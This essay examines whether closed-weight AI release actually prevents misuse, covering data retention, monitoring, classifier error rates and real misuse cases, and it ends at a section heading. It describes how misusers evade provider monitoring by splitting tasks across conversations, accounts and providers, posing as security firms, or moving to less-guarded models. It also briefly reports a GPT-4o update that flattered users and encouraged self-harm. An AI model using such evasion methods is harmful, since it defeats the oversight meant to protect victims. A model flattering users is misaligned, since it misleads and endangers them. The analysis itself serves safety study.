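# Do closed-weight AI models deliver the safety benefits of closed release?

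## What closed release is and why it is expected to be safer

The developer of a closed-weight AI model keeps the model file and lets other people use the model only through a service, as OpenAI does with GPT-5 and Anthropic does with Claude. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose file anybody can download, run and alter. Companies disagree about which kind of release suits the most capable models. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed release, while the chip maker NVIDIA, Meta and the model-sharing site Hugging Face favour open weights. The division is not strict, since OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025.

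The usual safety argument for closed release is that a company which runs a model itself can see what its customers do with it and stop those who misuse it. How much harm this ability prevents depends on how often the company checks, what it recognises as misuse, and whether the people it blocks come back.

### Weights, services and rules

The model file holds the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The model uses them to process inputs and generate outputs (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without telling anybody. They can also change how it behaves by training it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning.

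The weights of a closed-weight model stay on the machines of a provider, the company that runs the model and gives customers access to it. The provider is often the developer and sometimes a cloud company working with the developer. Members of the public usually type into a chat application. Businesses use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. In both cases, the provider's opportunities for control all come from the fact that every request goes to its machines.

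In a closed release, the developer does not release the model's weights, but the access it gives can vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists four levels of access commonly called closed: models nobody outside the company can use, models available only through a single application, models available through an API, and models that customers can also fine-tune through an API. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) classify access more finely, by which part of the model a developer shares, what people may do with that part, and which people may do it. A company may give the public a chat window and give an outside safety tester much deeper access to the same model.

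Two safeguards come up constantly in this debate, refusal training and filters outside the model. In refusal training, developers train a model on human judgements of its answers, then attack it with requests designed to produce harmful output and train it to decline them. This works, though imperfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a public exercise that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Refusal training changes the weights, so an open-weight model can have it too. A provider can also add a filter outside the model, typically a classifier, which is a program that scores a request, an answer or an account for signs of prohibited use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can ship such filters with an open-weight model, but anyone who runs the model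 can trivially switch them off.

The other safeguard is the usage policy, which sets out what a provider's customers may not do with the model. *PRISM* (2024) compared these policies and found that closed models had more restrictions, on average, in most categories of harm. It suggests that open developers write fewer rules partly because they know they cannot enforce them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions a case that gives this view some support, the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

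### The case for structured access

When OpenAI put GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, behind an API, it gave three reasons for not publishing the model. First, sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could have used the files. Third, the company expected misuse to be easier to handle through an API. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported the rest of the company's reasoning on misuse, which was that nobody can adjust access to an open-source model if it turns out to have harmful applications. The commercial motive does not make the safety reason false, but it does give a company grounds to choose closed release even if the safety benefit is small.

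Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, turned the intuition into a theory. Under structured access, the developer uses technical and often bureaucratic means to control how users interact with an AI system. These controls have to stop people from using the system harmfully and from escaping the restrictions by altering the system or making their own version.

A file of model weights is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which does work when a computer runs it. Developers who worry about misuse have often tried to share some of the information and withhold the rest. Shevlane thinks this cannot succeed, because no amount of know-how lets a person do only beneficial things. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its makers worried about offensive output. Users could either get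 nothing out of it or find substitute code online and get everything. Developers also cannot take information back once they have shared it, or stop the recipient from passing it on. A developer who lets people use the tool but keeps the information avoids these problems, and can allow some uses without giving up control of the model.

Shevlane then distinguishes two kinds of control. *Use controls* govern who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, such as refusal training or a filter. Others are procedures, some of which are available to a provider but not to a publisher of weights. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to give medical diagnoses can vet customers and turn away those who want it for diagnosis, instead of removing medicine from the training data. With GPT-3, OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe (picking keywords out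 of a passage), banned others (spam), and judged a third group case by case (writing social media posts). It could enforce those rules because it could monitor use and block violators. It could also change the rules later or withdraw a capability that proved harmful.

*Modification and reproduction controls* protect the use controls. A user who has no copy of the weights cannot retrain them. If customers need a customised model, the developer can fine-tune it for them without releasing the weights, and vet each proposed change for safety. The developer can also limit how many requests a customer sends, which hinders distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers).

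As an argument about what cloud delivery makes possible, this is hard to fault, but it does not measure how often providers catch misuse. Its examples also come from a period when OpenAI approved applications individually and discouraged outside developers from building open-ended chatbots, which are now the standard product. Individual vetting is much harder to sustain in a mass market. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Release* that managing a heavily used service can be costly, that competition pushes providers to deploy faster and reduce friction for users, and that neither open nor closed release may fully deal with misuse.

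Shevlane discusses at length the objection that structured access centralises power in the hands of AI companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists concentrated power, along with obstructed science, among the possible drawbacks of closed weights. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He adds that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. The second point seems right, but the first depends on institutions that mostly did not exist when he wrote.

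### What distinguishes open from closed models

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, came at the contrast from the open side and listed five properties that set open-weight models apart:

- **Broader access.** Developers may restrict who can download a model, but such limits are difficult to enforce.
- **Greater customisability.** Users can adapt the model in many ways, including ways that undo its safety training.
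- **Local use.** People can run and adapt the model on their own hardware, so that sensitive data need never reach the developer.
- **No way to rescind access.** The developer can stop further official downloads but cannot revoke existing copies.
- **Weak monitoring.** The developer does not see how people use the model by default, and so can hardly moderate it.

The safety argument depends mostly on the last two. Casper and colleagues illustrate recall with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

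Kapoor and colleagues write that developers of closed models can "in theory" reduce, restrict or block access when someone misuses them. They also note that some providers let customers fine-tune closed models, which raises problems similar to those of open weights because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts this but argues that removing safeguards is far cheaper with public weights, and irreversible. The difference between open and closed models is therefore one of degree, and its size depends on what checks a provider places on fine-tuning.

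### Closed is not the same as controlled

Monitoring does not divide neatly between open and closed models either. Many people who use open-weight models never download them. They send requests to a hosting company that runs the model for them, and that company is in much the same position as the provider of a closed model. Four cases show that the owner of a model's weights is not always the one supervising their use.

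| Case | Who could review the requests later | Who could stop the user |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight model with monitoring | The provider | The provider |
| Closed-weight model with no logs | Nobody at the provider | The provider, if it learns of the misuse some other way and still controls access |
| Open-weight model on a host that monitors | The host | The host, on its own service only |
| Open-weight model run at home | Nobody but the user | Nobody |

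A closed model can run without logs for ordinary reasons. A business may have a zero-data-retention contract, under which the provider does not store its requests and answers after serving them, subject to stated exceptions. A filter may still check each request as it arrives, but investigators will have no record to search for patterns. Or the developer may install the model on the customer's premises or devices, as happens with sensitive government work. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) uses this case to dispute the claim that developers can always restrict access to closed models, since a developer may be unable to withdraw the software once the customer has it. It also reports that an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models.

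An open-weight model may run on a commercial host that keeps logs. Solaiman and colleagues note that a company serving a model through an API can identify its users, limit how fast they send requests, and block them at any time, whoever made the weights. If a customer spread a fraud over two hundred requests in a month, each innocent by itself, the host could find the series in its records and close the account. The provider of the unlogged closed model could not reconstruct the series, so in this respect the closed model is less supervised than the open-weight one.

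Someone banned by a company that hosts an open-weight model can download the same weights and keep using the model, whereas someone who loses access to a closed model has no weights to download. How much this matters depends on the model's size. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, cost at least about $200,000, while much smaller models run on a personal computer. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) observes that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio now let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, without the monitoring that cloud services allow. For related reasons, Gomes objects to equating open with dangerous and closed with safe, and argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative may push people towards unmonitored use.

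### From closed release to less harm

The argument that closed release prevents misuse is easier to test when it is laid out in steps. It needs six premises.

1. **Use is visible.** The provider can examine the requests and answers, or enough of them to notice a problem.
2. **The provider recognises misuse.** Its classifiers and staff pick out prohibited use among a far larger volume of legitimate requests, many of which look similar.
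3. **The provider acts.** It blocks the request, warns the customer, closes the account or reports the matter, and does so in time to make a difference.
4. **The action lasts.** The person does not return through a new account, a stolen credential or an intermediary.
5. **Customers cannot remove the safeguards.** Neither fine-tuning nor any other permitted customisation strips out the model's refusals.
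6. **The misuse does not move elsewhere.** The person has no other model or tool that serves the purpose about as well. Researchers call the harm a model adds beyond what people could do with the other tools available to them its marginal risk.

Closed release by itself guarantees none of these. It makes the first four possible and the fifth easier to secure than it would be with public weights. The sixth depends largely on what other companies have released.

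Because most of the premises work in sequence, their shortfalls multiply. Take one kind of misuse, say the writing of messages for investment fraud, and imagine 1,000 people attempting it on a closed model. Suppose that 90% of them work where the provider can see them, which makes 900. Monitoring flags 70% of those, or 630. The provider acts against 80% of the flagged users, which leaves 504. Half of these stay out, so 252 really lose access. Of that group 60% find no substitute and give up, about 151 people. In one line:

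0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 ≈ 0.15

The provider has prevented about 15% of the misuse, although only one of the five figures is below 60%. These figures are all invented, and the true ones would vary by kind of misuse and by provider.

Each figure is also conditional on the one before it. The 50% is the share of users who stay out among those the provider has already caught and acted against, and the share for fraudsters in general may be quite different. Careless people are probably easier both to catch and to keep out. If so, bans work better on the people who receive them than they would on those who escaped notice, and multiplying percentages from unrelated studies can give a result that is too high or too low, depending on which group each study measured.

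The chain also leaves out two earlier effects. Refusals turn some people away before the provider has anything to detect, and deterrence keeps others from trying because they expect to be watched. The total benefit of closed release could therefore be well above 15% even if all five figures were correct. Premise 5 has no figure of its own here because it mainly protects the refusals.

If monitoring flagged every visible case, the share of misuse prevented would rise only from 15% to about 22%, whereas if every ban held, it would rise to 30%. Even a provider that managed 90% at each of the five steps would prevent only 59%. The calculation also assumes that people misuse the model repeatedly, so that closing an account prevents their later misuse. Where a single answer is enough to do the damage, a ban the following day comes too late, and only a refusal or a filter that works while the request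 is being processed can prevent the harm.

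## What a provider can and cannot see

A provider can see misuse if it has a record of it, meaning the text of the requests and answers, a link to the account they came from, and enough time to examine both. It may still fail to recognise the misuse, as when a company stores every message a fraudster sends but never notices the fraud. Conversely, a company with an excellent classifier has no record for it to search if a contract requires the company to discard each conversation once the answer is sent.

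A filter can check any request while the provider's machines process it. How much data from the request is still stored an hour or a month later, and who holds it, varies by customer.

### From the user to the model

Suppose a bookkeeper uses an accounting assistant that a software company has built on Claude. The company reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for offering models to its cloud customers. The bookkeeper pastes in a client's invoices and asks a question. The software company has her name, her login, her payment card and everything she types. It adds its own instructions and perhaps some of the earlier conversation to her question, then sends the combined text to Amazon under its own account.

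Amazon receives the text, but its customer is the software company. Unless that company attaches an identifier, Amazon cannot tell the bookkeeper's requests from those of the assistant's other users. Anthropic is one step further removed from the bookkeeper. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon is the data processor on Bedrock, meaning it handles the text on the customer's behalf.

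If the software company bought access from Anthropic directly, Anthropic would receive the text and hold the company's billing details, but it would not know who the bookkeeper was. An abusive user and hundreds of honest ones can therefore share a single account, and closing it cuts off all of them.

Anthropic partly addresses this with a feature, documented in its *User Profiles*, that lets a platform register its end customers so that each request identifies the person or company it is for. But Anthropic learns only what the platform chooses to pass on. The feature would not expose a proxy reseller, which forwards other people's requests in order to hide their identities.

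### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

The two companies' published retention terms are their own accounts of what they do. As of November 2026, OpenAI logs API use by default to look for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Some features also must store text to work. For example, OpenAI keeps a saved conversation until the customer deletes it.

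Anthropic's general limit for business customers is similar. It deletes text sent through its API within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?* According to its newer technical documentation, it keeps no conversation content by default except for its most capable models, so the usual period may now be shorter. If its classifiers flag a conversation as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

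Businesses with sensitive data can ask for zero data retention (ZDR), which both companies grant case by case and with exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review regardless of the contract, because US law requires it to report them. Under ZDR, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged text for the same two years. Customers can also accidentally use features that ZDR does not cover. For example, Anthropic stores batches of requests for 29 days and does not stop ZDR customers from submitting them.

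Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider loses the text that looked innocent at the time. An investigator would need that text to discover that it was part of something worse. OpenAI holds ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. In the bookkeeper's case, that would leave most of the supervision to a small software company.

In June 2026, Anthropic decided that this was too little for its most capable models. It now designates some of them as Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as substantially more capable than earlier generations and riskier if misused. The six models on the list include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers must accept 30 days' data retention to use them unless Anthropic expressly authorises otherwise. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, none of its staff can read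 the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI publicly took the opposite position and promised to keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. However, its terms let it withdraw ZDR on particular models from particular customers after written notice. Under what it calls Private Retention, OpenAI then stores the customer's text in encrypted form and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read what the classifiers flag.

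None of these exemptions extends to the general public. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and Anthropic excludes Claude's consumer plans too. Providers therefore keep fuller records on individuals than on many large companies. Someone using a bank's account may not work for the bank, even if the bank itself is unlikely to commit fraud. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials, which it says are difficult to detect without monitoring the traffic.

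### Cloud hosts and isolated networks

Many businesses buy access to closed models from the cloud company they already use. Amazon and Google each offer Claude through one route on which Anthropic processes the data and another on which the cloud company does. The table uses Anthropic's classification of these routes.

| Route to Claude | Data processor | Text retained from Covered Models |
|---|---|---|
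| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic handles it |
| Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon's cloud) | Anthropic | Anthropic handles it |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Same policy as direct access |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Customer sets retention for each Azure subscription |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Stays in Google's environment |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Stays in Amazon's environment |

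The 30-day rule for Covered Models applies on all these routes, and Anthropic's policy is that automated safety systems assess the stored text. On the last two routes, however, the record is in the cloud company's environment, and for every other Claude model the cloud company's terms determine whether there is a record. In such cases, closed release may protect the weights without giving the developer the evidence it would need to investigate a customer. If a customer uses both Bedrock and a direct account, the evidence is split between Amazon and Anthropic.

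This separation is greatest on a classified or isolated government network. If the network has no outside connection, every request goes to machines that the agency controls. Refusal training and any filters the agency leaves running still work there. But the developer can see logs only if the agency exports them or lets cleared staff read them on site, which depends on the contract and the agency's cooperation.

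### When every request looks harmless

The dispute over data retention is mostly about tasks that people split across conversations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats an example from OpenAI in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A student or a security engineer might ask any of these questions, but when one person asks them in that order, they begin to look like preparation for a break-in.

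A filter that judges one request at a time cannot connect related requests, however accurate it is, because no single request contains the evidence. It also cannot detect that someone has resubmitted a refused request hundreds of times with small changes, because it has no record of the earlier attempts. Anthropic adds that espionage and extortion campaigns may be visible only across many sessions and accounts.

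Both companies have since designed systems meant to find such patterns without storing customers' text in a form their own staff can read. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer keeps the text in storage it controls, and OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer sees the full alert and may share the text to appeal. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's version, which also stores the text in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff handle them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and to let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR until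 it was ready.

Sending flags to the customer works well against someone who has stolen the customer's password, but does little if the customer is misusing the model. OpenAI's alert goes to OpenAI itself, which can close the account and has a reason to, but it must decide from a label, without the text that might show the alert to be false.

How much of the traffic these systems store also matters. According to the consultancy Convective, in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, OpenAI began introducing its system on 22 September 2026, and the system saves an interaction for 30 days if a classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. The pieces of a well-divided task are exactly the requests that a classifier has no reason to refer, so catching them would depend on the sample. Imagine that the rule selects 10% of requests at random and that somebody divides a task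 into five. A pattern needs at least two of the five on record, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.9⁵ − (5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. For a campaign of 200 requests, the same rule would save about 20, which may be plenty. The 10% is invented, but at any modest rate sampling is much better at catching long campaigns than short ones.

Storing everything would solve that problem for one customer's traffic, but not for someone who splits a task between accounts at two businesses, because the records would be in two separate stores. Anthropic writes that effective detection has to connect activity across accounts, but its announcement does not explain how the new system would join records that different customers hold. Retention by one company also does not help when a person takes half the task to Claude and half to ChatGPT, since each provider could have a complete record of its half and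 still see only questions that look harmless. If the person does the most incriminating part on an open-weight model at home, nobody else has a record of that part.

### The case against keeping records

People tell these systems things they would otherwise tell a lawyer, a doctor or a colleague. Firms paste in privileged documents, patient records and the terms of deals that are not yet public. In regulated industries, rules often govern who may read such material, and Anthropic's business customers told it that only their own staff could review flagged conversations. A 30-day rule also applies to everyone. Nearly all of the stored text comes from people who have done nothing wrong, and they risk exposure so that the provider can look for the few who have.

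*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a newsletter article from August 2026, points out that "our employees can't see it" does not mean "our systems can't see it". The scanning software has to decrypt the text to read it, wherever the text is stored. The article also objects that the companies decide for themselves what counts as unsafe. A law firm cannot know in advance which of its conversations a classifier will flag. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, a reviewer may open the flagged conversations.

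Stored text can also leak, or a court can demand it. In 2025, during the New York Times' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never stored their data. The strongest argument for ZDR is that neither thieves nor courts can obtain records from a company that never stored them. A promise to delete records is weaker protection because the company can break or change it, and a court can override it. Moving the records into the customer's own cloud account reduces the developer's exposure, but the customer then holds records that a thief or a litigant might want.

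Compulsory retention can obstruct safety work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose its private questions. The same article reports that many businesses also declined to use the model. Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". But in explaining the rule or its replacement, it has not said how many attacks were revealed by 30 days of records that a filter working on single requests would have missed. Without that number, it is hard to judge whether the gain justifies the intrusion.

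A company can learn a good deal about misuse without its staff reading people's conversations. Anthropic's Clio, the best-known attempt at this, uses a language model to summarise conversations without identifying details, groups the summaries by subject, and shows analysts descriptions of the groups. An analyst might learn that a new style of investment scam has appeared, and how common it is, without reading any messages from victims or fraudsters. This reduces how much of people's conversations staff see, and it is well suited to finding out what kinds of misuse exist, including kinds for which nobody has yet written a classifier.

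Clio is much less suited to stopping a particular person. It drops groups that are too small, because a description of one user's conversations would identify that user, but this also hides a lone person with an unusual and dangerous project. Before closing an account, the provider has to trace a group back to the people in it and, to be fair to them, probably has to read what they wrote. Clio also can't later summarise conversations that a contract requires the provider to discard after answering.

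## Telling misuse from ordinary use

A provider that stores every conversation still has to work out which ones break its rules. Two rates measure how well it does this. The detection rate is the share of actual misuse that monitoring flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate use that it flags. A provider can improve either rate by flagging more or fewer conversations, but this worsens the other. Doing well on both is difficult because serious misuse is rare and often looks like ordinary work.

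### From filters to investigators

The first checks happen while the model is answering, when it may refuse or a classifier may block the request. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes filters on Anthropic's most capable models that block requests for ransomware or for help with stealing data in bulk. Such filters act before any harm occurs, but they have little information beyond the text they screen.

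Filters can also be stricter on some models than on others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's biology classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

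After the model has answered, software can examine an account's activity as a whole, which matters when no single message looks wrong. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play the members of more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these fake members talked to at least 25,000 real people in roughly 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion chatbot. According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any single exchange.

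Human investigators handle cases that software cannot settle. In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The classifier correctly blocked every related exchange but did not identify who was behind them. Anthropic's staff investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute, and they discovered a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models.

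Other investigations start with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account that produced pro-Russian radio material in the Central African Republic. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a suspected propaganda operation in Kenya. Outsiders can often see what the provider cannot, such as the posts a propagandist publishes or the messages a victim receives. Anthropic writes that it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live.

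Companies build new classifiers from what their investigators learn. Automated detection is therefore likely to work better on misuse that resembles earlier cases than on methods nobody has yet investigated.

### Why security testing defeats simple rules

Suppose somebody gives a model the address of a company's server and asks which programs on it are out of date and whether an intruder could exploit them. Security testers do this for their clients every day, but criminals do it too. The difference is whether the server's owner agreed, which the model can't tell from the request. Blocking all such requests would stop testers from using the model to find weaknesses before criminals do. But if the model helps anyone who claims to have permission, criminals can get the same help by lying.

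Much work in biology is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. Its classifier let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic built it to stop novices from making known biological weapons. The company concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such technical fields, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

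Anthropic already does something similar for security work. Guru and colleagues report that it sends riskier dual-use requests through a Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders keep using the models. Anthropic can then judge the person instead of the text, which is usually easier. The program also brings back some of the individual vetting that OpenAI did with GPT-3, along with its cost. It does not help if someone steals a verified tester's login.

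Some misuse has no technical content. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look up suppliers, request quotations and draft tender documents, apparently to obtain goods for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic says that such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane. Briefings written from the same account openly described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. Someone who read all of the account's activity could connect the briefings to the requests, but a rule that flagged price quotations would also flag many legitimate purchasing departments.

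### Rare misuse and false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when it searches a large population for something rare. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 are used for serious misuse. Its classifier flags 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would then flag about 900 accounts correctly and about 100,000 wrongly.

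It flags 900 of the 1,000 misusers. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,000 accounts, which is about 100,000. The share of flags that are right is

900 ÷ (900 + 100,000) ≈ 0.009

or less than 1%. The provider therefore sends the flagged accounts to a second review, which keeps 95% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones.

| | Misusing accounts | Legitimate accounts | Share misusing |
|---|---|---|---|
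| All accounts | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second review | 855 | About 1,000 | 46% |

After the second review, a flagged account is about fifty times more likely to belong to a misuser, yet more than half of the accounts still flagged belong to legitimate customers. If the provider closed them all, it would stop 855 misusers but cut off about 1,000 legitimate customers. It would also have missed 145 misusers, 100 at the first stage and 45 at the second.

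At ten minutes for each flagged account, the second review would take nearly 17,000 hours. If that many flags arrived every month, the provider would need about 105 full-time reviewers. In practice, software has to do much of the second review too.

The 46% also depends on the two stages making their mistakes independently. The reviewer must be no more likely to misjudge an innocent account that the classifier flagged than any other innocent account. Dual-use work makes this doubtful. For example, a hacking instructor's account may look suspicious to both the classifier and the reviewer for the same reason. If the second review kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 10,000 innocent accounts would remain flagged, and only 8% of the flags would be correct.

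The same arithmetic explains why tips are valuable. Suppose another company's warning narrows the search to 1,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to scammers. The original classifier would flag 90 of the scammers and, on average, about one innocent account. Roughly 99% of its flags would be right because misuse is common in this smaller group. Investigators can also narrow the search themselves by looking for accounts that share payment details or internet infrastructure with one they have already caught. A person who works alone and shares nothing with known offenders stays in the large pool, where nearly every flag is wrong.

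A provider can tolerate more false alarms when it blocks answers than when it closes accounts, so it can reasonably block an answer on weaker evidence. A wrongly blocked answer may delay the customer by a few minutes, whereas a wrongly closed account may stop a business from working.

### What 832 banned accounts show

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for computer attacks between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's threat investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers included only those for which they had enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the sample omits some accounts that Anthropic banned for such attacks.

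They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. They added these elements instead of multiplying them so that an account could still score highly when one was missing. Someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would otherwise have scored zero. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

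The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, especially inside networks they have already entered. They concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

That concession matters because better detection could produce the same figures without any change in misuse. For example, suppose each half of the year had 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers. If Anthropic caught 400 of the low-risk group and 200 of the higher-risk group in the first half, 33% of the accounts it banned would be higher-risk. If it caught 400 and 510 in the second half, the share would rise to 56%. Better detection could therefore explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had more than doubled its detection rate for the higher-risk group.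 It may well account for only part of the rise, but the study's data can't show how much.

The study also found that technical skill was a weak predictor of risk. After the researchers removed skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28, which suggests that differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in that score. The number of techniques an attacker used predicted risk about as weakly, with a correlation of 0.27. What the attackers asked for was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines inside a network they had broken into had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

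If this is right, a provider cannot find the most dangerous users by looking for experts or for people who make many kinds of suspicious request. But the scores rely partly on Anthropic's own classifiers, so they reflect what the company already considers dangerous. The study also includes only people who were caught. Highly skilled attackers may be better at avoiding bans, so the data may be missing the attackers who matter most.

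### Two espionage campaigns

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. It estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

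The group exploited both problems described above. Its members claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless alone. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a human could type them. (Anthropic's shorter announcement first said thousands per second, which the company corrected the next day.) A slower attacker would have been harder to distinguish from a busy programmer.

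Anthropic then investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it identified them and notifying victims where it thought appropriate. By then, the attackers had already stolen passwords and private data and created hidden ways back into their victims' systems. There were also signs that they had passed their access to other teams. Banning the accounts stopped the group from using Claude through them but did not remove the group from its victims' networks. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so how long it took to notice is unknown.

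Afterwards, close to the middle of the year that Guru and colleagues studied, the company expanded its detection and improved its classifiers for computer attacks. Many accounts in the second half of their data were therefore under closer monitoring for attacks like this one, which makes it more likely that better detection explains some of the rise in risk. The case also illustrates why counting techniques is a poor way to find dangerous users. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk ones.

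The most extensive espionage case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involves a group it calls GTG-20006. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage, and its attribution agrees with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The attackers used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting the stolen files. Whenever security products recognised their malware, they used AI to rework it.

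Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and operations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Before Anthropic disrupted it, the group had

- copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components;
- stolen the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart;
- broken into at least three companies that run hotel wifi, in order to reach their guests' devices;
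- taken mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office;
- stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

This is a lot of harm for a campaign that counts as a monitoring success. Anthropic does not say when the group started using Claude, when it noticed, or how long the operation lasted. It may have stopped the group early in a much larger plan or missed the activity for months. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats Anthropic's main figures but does not confirm them independently. Microsoft, however, published its own report on the hotel wifi method in July 2026, which shows that the model's provider was not the only company able to see part of the operation.

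### A scam that WhatsApp noticed

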